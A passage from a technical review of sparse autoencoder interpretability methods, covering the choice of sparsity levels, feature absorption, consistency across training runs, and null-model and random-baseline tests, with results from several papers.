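where dⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j and c is the decoder's bias. Take 500 inputs from the larger toy model and let n be 12. With correct latents, only about 11 × 500 = 5,500 values should be clearly above zero, so the 6,000th largest should be small. The number n has to be larger than any plausible L0, and values up to about half the number of latents worked well. Researchers train SAEs at many values of L0 and look for the lowest sₙ.

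In the toy model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried L0 values from 2 to 25, with five random seeds for each. The score sₙ was lowest at the true L0 of 11, both for n = 12 and for n = 18. A simpler measure, the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions, was also lowest at 11. With JumpReLU SAEs, sₙ was lowest when L0 was at or slightly above its true value.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both, the score rose steeply once L0 dropped below about 200. SAEs with L0 in the same region also gave the best results on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a classifier may use only a few latents. This agreement is useful because neither the SAE's training nor the diagnostic used the probing tasks' labels. But latents can be useful for classification without matching the network's own features.

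The diagnostic is better at revealing an L0 that is too low than one that is too high. Llama's curve had a distinct minimum, but in layer 5 of Gemma the score stayed almost flat above an L0 of 200, and its lowest point fell somewhere in that flat region. There may also be no single correct L0. In layer 12 of Gemma, a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750 had more projections close to zero than one with an L0 of 200, but it also had a separate group of large projections. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

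Most of the open-source SAEs they found on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such dictionaries, had an L0 below 100, and they conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. The evidence is fairly direct for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, where they estimate the correct L0 to be 200 to 250, but for other models they are extrapolating from three layers of two small models. Engels and colleagues analysed the errors of SAEs with about 60 active latents in a larger Gemma model, so feature mixing may have contributed to those errors.

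An SAE with too low an L0 may also be hard to repair. In the toy model, lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training still produced the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong. For researchers who adjust L0 during training, starting high is therefore safer than starting low.

### How much recovery depends on K

Too high a setting can also do serious damage. The fall in recovery from 98.4 to 23.4 percent cited earlier comes from Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. They placed 128 random feature directions in 42 dimensions. Half the inputs combined 3 features and half combined 20, for an average of 11.5. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents and counted a feature as recovered if the cosine between its direction and some latent's direction was above a chosen cutoff.

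| Cutoff | TopK, K = 20 | TopK, K = 30 | TopK, K = 50 | Group Bias Adaptation, wide frequency range | Group Bias Adaptation, wrong frequency range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 98.4% | 94.5% | 100% | 38.3% |
| 0.9 | 98.4% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 100% | 3.9% |

The size of the drop depends on the cutoff. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26°, and 0.8 to about 37°. At K = 50, most features had a latent that pointed in roughly the right direction, but not closely enough to pass the 0.9 cutoff. This fits the finding in *Sparse but Wrong* that setting L0 too high does less harm than setting it too low. The best of the three K values matched the maximum number of features active on any input, not the average, although Chen and colleagues did not test values below 20. A TopK SAE uses the same K for every input, so it cannot match the true L0 when the number of active features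 varies this much.

In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) ran a test in which every input had exactly three active features. TopK recovered features about as well as their own method, which found nearly all of them. Varying numbers of active features may therefore explain part of the later result, but the two tests also used different numbers of features and dimensions.

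Their method, Group Bias Adaptation, makes an assumption about how often each feature occurs instead of how many occur together. It divides the latents into groups with different target frequencies and lowers a latent's bias when it is active more often than its target. With targets ranging from 0.1 to 50 percent of inputs, it recovered every feature. Each feature occurred on about 9 percent of inputs, and when the highest target was only 1 percent, the method did worse than any of the TopK SAEs. Researchers still have to choose the range of targets, but a wide range is easier to choose than an exact K.

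### Whether a sparse description exists at all

A sweep over L0 has a lowest point whatever the data. The toy data in *Sparse but Wrong* always consisted of sparse features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they considered only features that satisfy the linear representation hypothesis. Their check shows that the minimum marks the true L0 when one exists, but not what the curve looks like otherwise. A clear minimum in a language model is therefore not yet evidence that its features are sparse. One control would be to repeat the sweep on random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, like those Lee and Heimersheim used as a baseline for SAE errors. If the curve looked the same, the minimum would not be evidence of sparsity.

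An L0 of 200 is also less sparse than it sounds. It is under 1 percent of the dictionary's 32,768 latents, but Gemma-2-2b's activations have only 2,304 dimensions. The growth rates that Garg and colleagues derived imply that storing 200 active features out of 32,768 needs a width of roughly 200 × log(32,768/200), or about 1,000, if the decoder may use any algorithm. Reading them all with one linear map needs a width closer to 200², or 40,000. Both figures leave out constant factors, so they only suggest that an encoder that takes a single linear step may not be able to separate the features cleanly if 200 really are active at once. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* similarly finds, in a theoretical model, that SAEs generally can't fully recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

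*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* shows that an SAE can have the correct dictionary directions and reconstruct the data exactly, yet still assign the wrong strengths to its latents. The score sₙ uses only the decoder and the activations, so it cannot detect this fault. An auditor who wants to treat an inactive latent as evidence that a feature is absent would have to test the encoder separately, for example on inputs where the feature is known to be present.

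## Testing whether each unit stands for one concept

Researchers usually name a latent after reading the inputs that activate it most strongly. If those inputs are all about deception, they call it the deception latent. This check misses any deceptive inputs on which the latent stays inactive, and it can't show whether the concept breaks down into simpler ones.

Another check is to compare dictionaries, much as Hausman compared two estimators that should agree. If a network has a single set of atomic features and SAEs recover them, SAEs with different random seeds, sizes or training texts should learn many of the same latents. If they don't, at least one of those two assumptions is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, because all the SAEs may make the same mistake.

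### Splitting and absorption

A concept with one latent in a small SAE may have several narrower latents in a larger one. Researchers call this feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens that begin with a capital "L" and another for those that begin with a lowercase "l". This kind of splitting does little harm because both latents are easy to find and together they cover the concept.

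Feature absorption is more troublesome. A latent appears to stand for a general concept but stays inactive on some instances of it. On those instances, a more specific latent also supplies the general concept's direction. This can happen when features form a hierarchy, so that the specific feature (the child) occurs only when the general one (the parent) does.

Let p be the direction of "starts with S" and c the direction of "short". They are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when present. Ignoring all other features, most words that start with S produce the activation p, and the word "short" produces p + c. The table compares an SAE that keeps the two features separate with one that absorbs the parent feature, "starts with S".

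| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent: encoder, decoder | p, p | p − c, p |
| Child latent: encoder, decoder | c, c | √2 c, (p + c)/√2 |
| Strengths of parent and child latents on p | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Strengths of parent and child latents on p + c | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty on p + c, in units of λ | 2 | 1.41 |

Both SAEs reconstruct every input exactly, so they differ only in the penalty, which is lower with absorption. The reduction is the same as for the "blue square" latent. Here, though, the parent latent remains and seems reliable because every word that activates it starts with S, yet it doesn't activate on "short". Training similarly favours absorption in a TopK SAE, since absorption frees one of the K active latents for something else.

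Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as the child latent takes over more of the parent's direction, so training would not settle at an intermediate point. They also trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature could occur only alongside its parent, the SAE absorbed the parent.

The parent latent can weaken even when the hierarchy is imperfect. In another run, the child occurred without its parent 5 percent of the time, and the parent latent's strength still fell from 1 to 0.67 when both were present. When the parent's strength varied slightly, its latent usually stayed on in the child's presence, but only at about 0.22.

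Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using a spelling task, because the correct answers are known. They prompted Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of various words, trained a linear probe for each letter, and compared the probes with the latents of published SAEs. No SAE did as well as the probes. Latents in the sparser SAEs tended to miss many words that began with their letter, while latents in the less sparse SAEs also activated on words that began with other letters.

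One latent in layer 3 detected words that start with S fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A second latent, which responds to "short" in any capitalization, activated instead. The second latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the first's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off affected the model's preference for S far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the second latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect, so the model was using the S direction that this latent had absorbed.

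They then counted such cases automatically among words that the probe classified correctly. A word counted if all the main latents for its letter were inactive and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had a much larger effect on the answer than the rest. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The count probably misses cases, since it leaves out main latents that are weakened but still active and concepts that several latents absorb together. However, the alignment requirement is lax. A latent's cosine with the probe only has to exceed 0.025, and about one in nine random directions would meet that threshold in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so most of the evidence comes from the effect of switching latents off.

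Spelling has unusually strict hierarchies, and these experiments don't show how often absorption affects concepts such as deception. But absorption could mislead an auditor. If a latent for forged invoices had absorbed the deception direction, the deception latent could respond correctly to every example in its description and still miss forged invoices.

### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

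If larger SAEs only split the latents of smaller ones, they would describe the same information in finer detail. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If adding a latent reduces the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already has, and the researchers can swap it with its counterparts there. Since they could not try every combination, they used the cosine between decoder directions to predict which case applied. For GPT-2 small, they treated a latent as new if its cosine with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

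By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were missing from a smaller SAE with 768 latents. One of the missing latents responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterpart in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs that activated this latent than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher. This is good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, and it supports the earlier explanation that missing features cause part of the reconstruction error.

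Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one. Combining features, such as "blue" and "square", would produce this pattern, but splitting would not. Leask and colleagues therefore trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. Its 2,304 meta-latents rebuilt the directions of 49,152 ordinary latents, using about four for each. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

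The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the directions. To check whether the breakdowns made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents. They then asked it which of five latents the meta-latents came from. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The test was fairly easy, because the four wrong options were random latents and roughly matching the topic would often have been enough.

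The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which is stronger evidence. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE, and retraining the encoder, made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so large dictionaries do reuse directions that small ones contain. The network may still have an atomic Einstein feature. The unexplained 45 percent may include whatever is specific to Einstein, and a network might store a separate Einstein feature close to "scientist" because the two have similar effects on its output. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

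### Changing only the random seed

A small SAE may differ from a large one simply because it has fewer latents, but this can't explain differences between SAEs of the same size. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on activations from part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their latents. They saw the same effect in three language models and several SAE designs, and conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a complete and universal list of the features a model uses.

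Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They pair the latents of two dictionaries one to one and compute

agreement = (1/n) × the largest possible sum of |cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)| over the n pairs

where dᵢ and d′ⱼ are decoder directions from the first and second dictionary. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on Pythia-160M, reached about 0.80. This does not directly contradict the figure of 30 percent, which is a share of latents that match and not an average cosine. The 0.80 is also close to a best case, because the researchers chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. The papers do conflict on one point: Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than ReLU SAEs, while Song and colleagues found them among the most stable. They used different models, dictionary sizes, settings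 and measures, so the reason is unclear.

Agreement was much higher for latents that were active more often. The average cosine was 0.51 for latents active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million, 0.84 for those active on 54 to 1,200, and 0.96 for those active on more than 26,700. Latents for rare behaviours, which matter most in many audits, are therefore the least likely to reappear in a second run.

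SAEs can find the true features and still agree poorly between runs. Song and colleagues created synthetic data with 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The average cosine similarity between the features and their matched latents was 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. With twice as many latents as features, several latents can fit the same feature about equally well, and each run ends up with a different selection. With 80 latents and 800 features, the average cosine similarity fell to 0.75 and agreement fell to 0.60.

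The measure also needs a baseline. In a smaller test with 16 features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs recovered the features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, and ReLU SAEs with 0.63. The ReLU result is little better than chance, since the best pairing of two random sets of 16 directions in eight dimensions averages about 0.6.

Runs with different seeds may also disagree because some features have several dimensions. If a feature fills its space evenly, many sets of latents cover it equally well, and each seed may lead to a different set. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites research that fits this explanation. That research found that the latents that differ between seeds cluster in small subspaces, which recur from run to run. It also found that these latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction.

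High agreement between seeds would not rule out absorption. If two SAEs had both absorbed "starts with S" into "short", their latents would be identical and contain the same error. The seven weekday latents would also match across runs, although together they describe one circle. Agreement between seeds can therefore suggest that a latent is not an accident of training, but it provides little evidence that the latent is atomic.

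### Changing the amount of data

Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on all of a data set and on a fixed fraction of it will converge to the same dictionary under four conditions:

1. Both runs use the same design and training objective.
2. As the data grow, the loss on each sample approaches its true average.
3. Training comes close to the lowest possible loss.
4. All dictionaries with the lowest loss contain the same directions, apart from their order.

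The last condition is identifiability, and the others concern the quality of the estimate. If two dictionaries still disagree with plenty of data, at least one condition has failed, but the disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which.

The experiments compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Each comparison paired latents with those in the reference SAE twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. In the table, "same partner" means that both pairings chose the same reference latent, and "strict match" means that both cosine similarities also exceeded 0.7. The results are for Gemma-2-2B.

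| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

By 25 million tokens, reconstruction had almost reached the reference level, but most latents still lacked a strict match. Having the same partner is weak evidence by itself that two latents represent the same concept. In one such pair, with moderately similar directions, the smaller run's latent responded to medical terms, while the reference latent responded to mathematics and code.

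More data clearly helped, but the figures don't show how much of the remaining gap is due to data. Measuring that would require comparing them with the agreement between two full-size runs with different seeds. The results of Paulo and Belrose suggest that this agreement could also be low. The runs in the paper also seem to have started from the same random weights, because in two of the three example pairs, the matched latents have the same position among thousands in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely by chance. Runs with independent starting weights might agree even less.

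### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues give the strongest reply to these results, arguing that atomic features would produce much of this instability. They assume the sparse additive model, and their uniqueness theorem, described earlier, follows from it when features combine freely enough. Real SAEs are too small to include every feature, so their reply depends on their result about narrow dictionaries, which they call the recovery principle.

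Let qᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, with the features numbered from most to least common. An SAE with m latents recovers feature i if

qᵢ ≥ C × (qₘ₊₁ + qₘ₊₂ + … + q_M)

where M is the total number of features and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. In words, a feature must be common compared with all the features that don't fit in the dictionary put together. The SAE must also use the right K and come close to the best possible reconstruction, and each feature must sometimes occur without each of the others. As the dictionary grows, the sum on the right shrinks and the SAE recovers more features, starting with the most common. Two SAEs may then differ in their rare latents while sharing the common ones.

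Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing a small vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a pavement every day might coin one word for both. To describe a tree by itself, they would then need a second word meaning "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would have been simpler.

The mathematical guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the guarantee covers a constant times √m features, where m is the dictionary size. For a dictionary of 4,096, √m is 64. If frequencies fall as 1/i, roughly as word frequencies do, it covers almost none. SAEs recovered far more features than this in the researchers' simulations, so the bound may understate how many they can recover.

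A second version of the theorem covers hierarchies, and there the disagreement with Chanin and colleagues turns on two assumptions. If the parent has strength s and the child has strength t, absorption relies on the identity

s·p + t·c = (s − t)·p + t·(p + c)

The new strength of the parent latent, s − t, can't be negative, so the identity is usable only if the child is never stronger than the parent. Peng and colleagues assume that the child is sometimes stronger. They also replace the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit of K active latents, so using fewer than K has no benefit. Under these assumptions, a large enough SAE has a latent that is active whenever the parent is present. In Chanin and colleagues' experiment with varying strengths, the parent was sometimes weaker than the child, but an SAE with a sparsity penalty still absorbed most of the parent.

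### Three predictions and what could have refuted them

To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, for uses such as search. They used about 90 million texts and SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. They counted two latents as a match if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7.

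| Prediction | Result | What would have counted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many latents in a small SAE have matches in every larger SAE | True of 73% (Gemini) and 69% (Nemotron) of latents in SAEs with 4,096 | A share near zero, as if larger SAEs replaced every broad latent with narrower ones |
| SAEs trained on different texts share many latents | 26% to 59% shared | Overlap as low as that of principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance: 1% in the median case and 15% at most |
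| Large enough SAEs recover both parents and children | At every level of three hierarchies, average F1 was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents | Parent latents that kept getting worse as the SAEs grew |

The first result is the most impressive, because a theory in which latents only split would predict the opposite. Changing the SAE's size also seems to reduce the share of matching latents only slightly more than changing the seed does. For Gemini SAEs with 32,768 latents, 54.5 percent of latents matched across two seeds, and 48.5 percent had matches in both larger SAEs. As the theory predicts, common latents persisted more often than rare ones.

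The second result is less decisive. Principal components are known to depend heavily on the data, so they are not very hard to beat. The five data sets also overlapped, with eight of the ten possible pairs sharing some training texts.

For the third prediction, the hierarchies were the first letters of words, the locations of cities, and the classification of species. In the Gemini SAEs, one latent detects words starting with "a" better than any other. The next table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning that activated it.

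| Latents in the SAE | K | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The medium-sized SAE had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and their directions also contained some of the general "a" direction, much as "short" contained "starts with S". In the largest SAE, the general latent was again active on nearly all the words. But K increased along with size, so the return of general latents can't be attributed to size alone. When Peng and colleagues also gave the smaller SAEs a K of 128, the temporary loss of coverage disappeared. They infer that splitting may result mainly from too tight a limit on active latents, which fits the earlier evidence that most published SAEs have too low an L0.

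The theory could have failed these tests, but there was no exact pass mark, because the theory does not specify C and so gives no basis for judging whether 70 percent is high or low. A disappointing result could also have been blamed on the wrong K, poor training, or features that rarely occur apart. And latents can persist without being atomic, as the weekday latents probably would. However, Peng and colleagues suggest that curved shapes like the one the weekdays form are compatible with atomic features, because features that tend to occur together can form a curve even if their directions are unrelated.

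Embedding models may also organize information differently from the next-token predictors that auditors usually study. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the internal activations of language models next. One such test could repeat the first-letter experiment on Gemma-2-2B with increasingly wide SAEs, raising K along with the width. If the theory holds there, the latent for "starts with S" should eventually activate on "short".

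## Comparing results with random networks and random dictionaries

A result such as 70 percent matching latents is hard to judge without knowing how the same method scores on a system that lacks the structure researchers claim to have found. In a null test, researchers build such a system, called a null model, and run their whole method on it. If the null model scores as high as the real system, the score is not evidence of that structure.

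An auditor has to run every step of the analysis on the null model, including any search. Suppose the auditor looks through 73,728 latents for the one that best separates deceptive texts from honest ones. If each latent in the null model has a one in 10,000 chance of separating them equally well, about seven will do so by chance. The auditor should therefore repeat the search on the null model and compare the best latent from each.

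The dead salmon was a null model in this sense, because a dead fish cannot judge emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces the idea through later work on neural networks. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a network's output, and found that some still looked plausible after the network's weights had been randomized. Other researchers found that probes could recover information from random embeddings with high accuracy. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which a probe is trained to predict an arbitrary label assigned to each word. A probe that succeeds at this has memorized the words' labels, so Hewitt and Liang judged probes by how much better the probes did on the real task than on the control.

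### The test and its null models

To turn the comparison into a p-value, researchers apply the method to B null models and compute

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

If the real network were another draw from the same distribution as the B null models, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 networks, and would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). The added 1 counts the real network. Without it, ranking above every null model would give p = 0, however few null models there were. With 20 null models the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual 5 percent level. With 100 it is 0.0099. The test is valid for any B, but it uses only ranks, so a tiny improvement can have a small p-value, and researchers should also report the size of the difference.

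*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several kinds of null model, and the choice depends on the claim.

| Null model | What it preserves | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the input text | Would these alone produce the result? |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | Also the learned vector for each token | Was the structure already in the embeddings? |
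| One block of layers reset | Everything the other blocks learned | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Activations rotated at random | All lengths and angles | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
| Shuffled labels | The activations | Could a probe reach this accuracy by fitting noise? |
| Early checkpoint | The architecture and some of the training | Does the result appear before the network can do the task? |

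An unsuitable null model makes the test useless. For example, a linear probe can predict labels equally well from the original activations and from a rotated copy of them. That is no reason to doubt the probe, although the same result would be a reason to doubt a claim about one particular neuron.

The paper applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 null models for each. In the first, probes used the layers of BERT, an early Google language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. Every layer gave much better results than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the same layer with random weights. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average of a review's vectors retains some information about which words the review contains, and a probe can learn that "terrible" indicates a negative review. When the probes predicted parts of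 speech, only BERT's middle layers did better than the null models.

The third task was the earlier example of place names in Pythia-160m. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced the explained variance from about 45 percent to about 38 percent, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the last layers, the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above the null models. Training therefore added something, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. The failures show only that the probe can get the information without anything the other layers learned, not that those layers lack it.

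### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the test on SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK SAEs on five versions of each:

- the trained model;
- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
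- the same, but with the trained embeddings;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on texts that activated the latent. It then judged which marked tokens in a set of texts fitted the description. The score is the probability that it ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

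In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. The trained and random versions were also much closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control. Their interpretability scores differed more in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores separate a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

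The interpretability score also did not reflect other differences. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with a very small dictionary and only four active latents. These SAEs had clearly worse reconstructions but similar interpretability scores.

Many of the random networks' latents respond to a single token. One was active on "Christian" in "Hans Christian Andersen" and in "Christian leaders". Such a latent is easy to describe and its activity is easy to predict, although it doesn't distinguish the name from the religion.

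Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t, among its strongest examples. This quantity, the entropy, is zero for a latent that responds to one token. With logarithms to base 2, it is 3 for a latent that responds equally to eight. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers. In random models it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. Some latents in the trained model combined high entropy with a good interpretability score, which is what one would expect of an abstract concept. In the random models, latents with high entropy tended to have poor scores.

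Random weights leave much of the text's structure intact. If an activation is a sparse sum of feature directions, multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂) + … + aₘ(Wfₘ)

Only the directions change, so the result is as sparse as before. A transformer's nonlinear steps may also add sparsity. Heap and colleagues found that passing word vectors, or even Gaussian noise, through a small random network made them easier to reconstruct sparsely. They don't know which effect matters more in transformers. Either way, a good sparse reconstruction is weak evidence that a network learned sparse features in training.

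### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained network and randomizes parts of the SAE instead. It first tests ordinary SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active features. The SAEs have 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data.

The earlier result of 3 features out of 3,200 comes from a version in which all features were equally common. In that version, three of the four designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of different sizes) explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the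 features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

TopK's success in the first version shows that the activations contained enough information to find the features, so the other designs failed for a different reason. The researchers suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features per input leaves fewer other dictionaries that training could settle on. The features were also unusually crowded. The growth rate that Garg and colleagues derived implies that 20 active features out of 3,200 need a width of roughly 20 × log(3,200/20), or about 100, which was the full width of the activations. SAEs may do better when features are less crowded.

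For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, the researchers built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions keep their random starting values, and the encoder learns as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions stay random, and only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

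They compared these with fully trained SAEs on three tests besides reconstruction. The interpretability test resembles the one Heap and colleagues used. In the probing test, a classifier has to recognize a concept, such as the language of a text, from one latent, and guessing scores 0.5. The editing test swaps latent values to change one fact without affecting others. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at making the change and success at leaving the other facts alone.

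In the paper's summary, the baselines score 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for trained SAEs. The table gives more detailed results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
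| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Different baselines scored best on probing and editing, and none came close to the trained SAE on both. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on editing. TopK's advantage on synthetic data didn't carry over, since its frozen versions also came close to the trained version.

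How much these results count against SAEs depends on whether the baselines are null models, and the soft-frozen decoder may not be one. If r is a latent's random starting direction and f is a feature direction perpendicular to it, the rule allows the latent to move to 0.8r + 0.6f. Its cosine with the feature is then 0.6, whereas a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02. The researchers calculate that a random start is almost never within reach of a given feature, but this rules out only close alignment. A stricter limit of 0.95 would reduce the possible cosine to about 0.31. When they tried it, probing fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681, so most of the performance remains when the decoder has much less freedom to learn.

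The frozen decoder is also not a null model for interpretability or probing, because both tests depend on when a latent is active. The encoder determines that, and this baseline's encoder is trained normally. The frozen encoder is a fairer comparison. Its probing score of 0.638 is still about 62 percent of the way from guessing to the trained SAE's score, and roughly 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. With tens of thousands of random latents, some will match almost any common concept by chance.

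The close match on editing means less in the other settings. One frozen SAE for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing, but it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the corresponding trained SAE. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because it fails to change the target fact but leaves all the other facts unchanged.

### Whether the SAE or the score is at fault

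When a trained system and a null model get the same score, either the method found nothing in the trained system that the null model lacks, or the score doesn't measure the difference. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the first version of Heap and colleagues' paper, several participants give the second explanation. One points out that all three latents shown for the random network respond to single tokens, which are the easiest for a language model to describe. The same participant cites a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained an SAE on a random one-layer model. They also found many single-token latents but could not make much sense of the others, and concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

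The entropy results support this reply. If the SAEs had found the same kind of latent in both networks, the entropy would have been similar too. Heap and colleagues agree that their results don't show that SAEs miss what a network has learned. They also note that an SAE may describe a random network faithfully, since the network has features that carry information about tokens even though it has no learned computation.

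The reply defends SAEs but weakens the evidence for them, so an auditor who trusts a deception latent because of its interpretability score needs another reason to trust it.

A reliable score should also be high when the structure it is meant to measure is present. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested this for SAEBench, a standard set of SAE evaluations, using synthetic data with 16,384 known features. The test included a perfect SAE, built from the true directions and strengths of the 4,096 most common features. The spurious correlation removal score, which measures how well deleting latents removes a bias from a classifier, ranked this perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, that score and a related one fell during training at some settings, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

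Probing did better, with results that rose and fell with how closely the latents matched the true features. But on the simplest tasks, accuracy was too close to its ceiling to distinguish good dictionaries from mediocre ones. It was above 99 percent for almost every trained SAE, even though the average cosine between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin also evaluated one published SAE five times with different random seeds to see how much the scores vary by chance. Scores from two single evaluations have to differ by about 0.035 on one-latent probing, or 0.016 on interpretability, for the difference to be reliable. By that standard, the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in probing could be due to chance, while the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 in interpretability is probably real. These thresholds are a rough guide, because they don't account for variation between training runs,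 and because the two papers' procedures differ in detail.

### Controlling false discoveries among many latents

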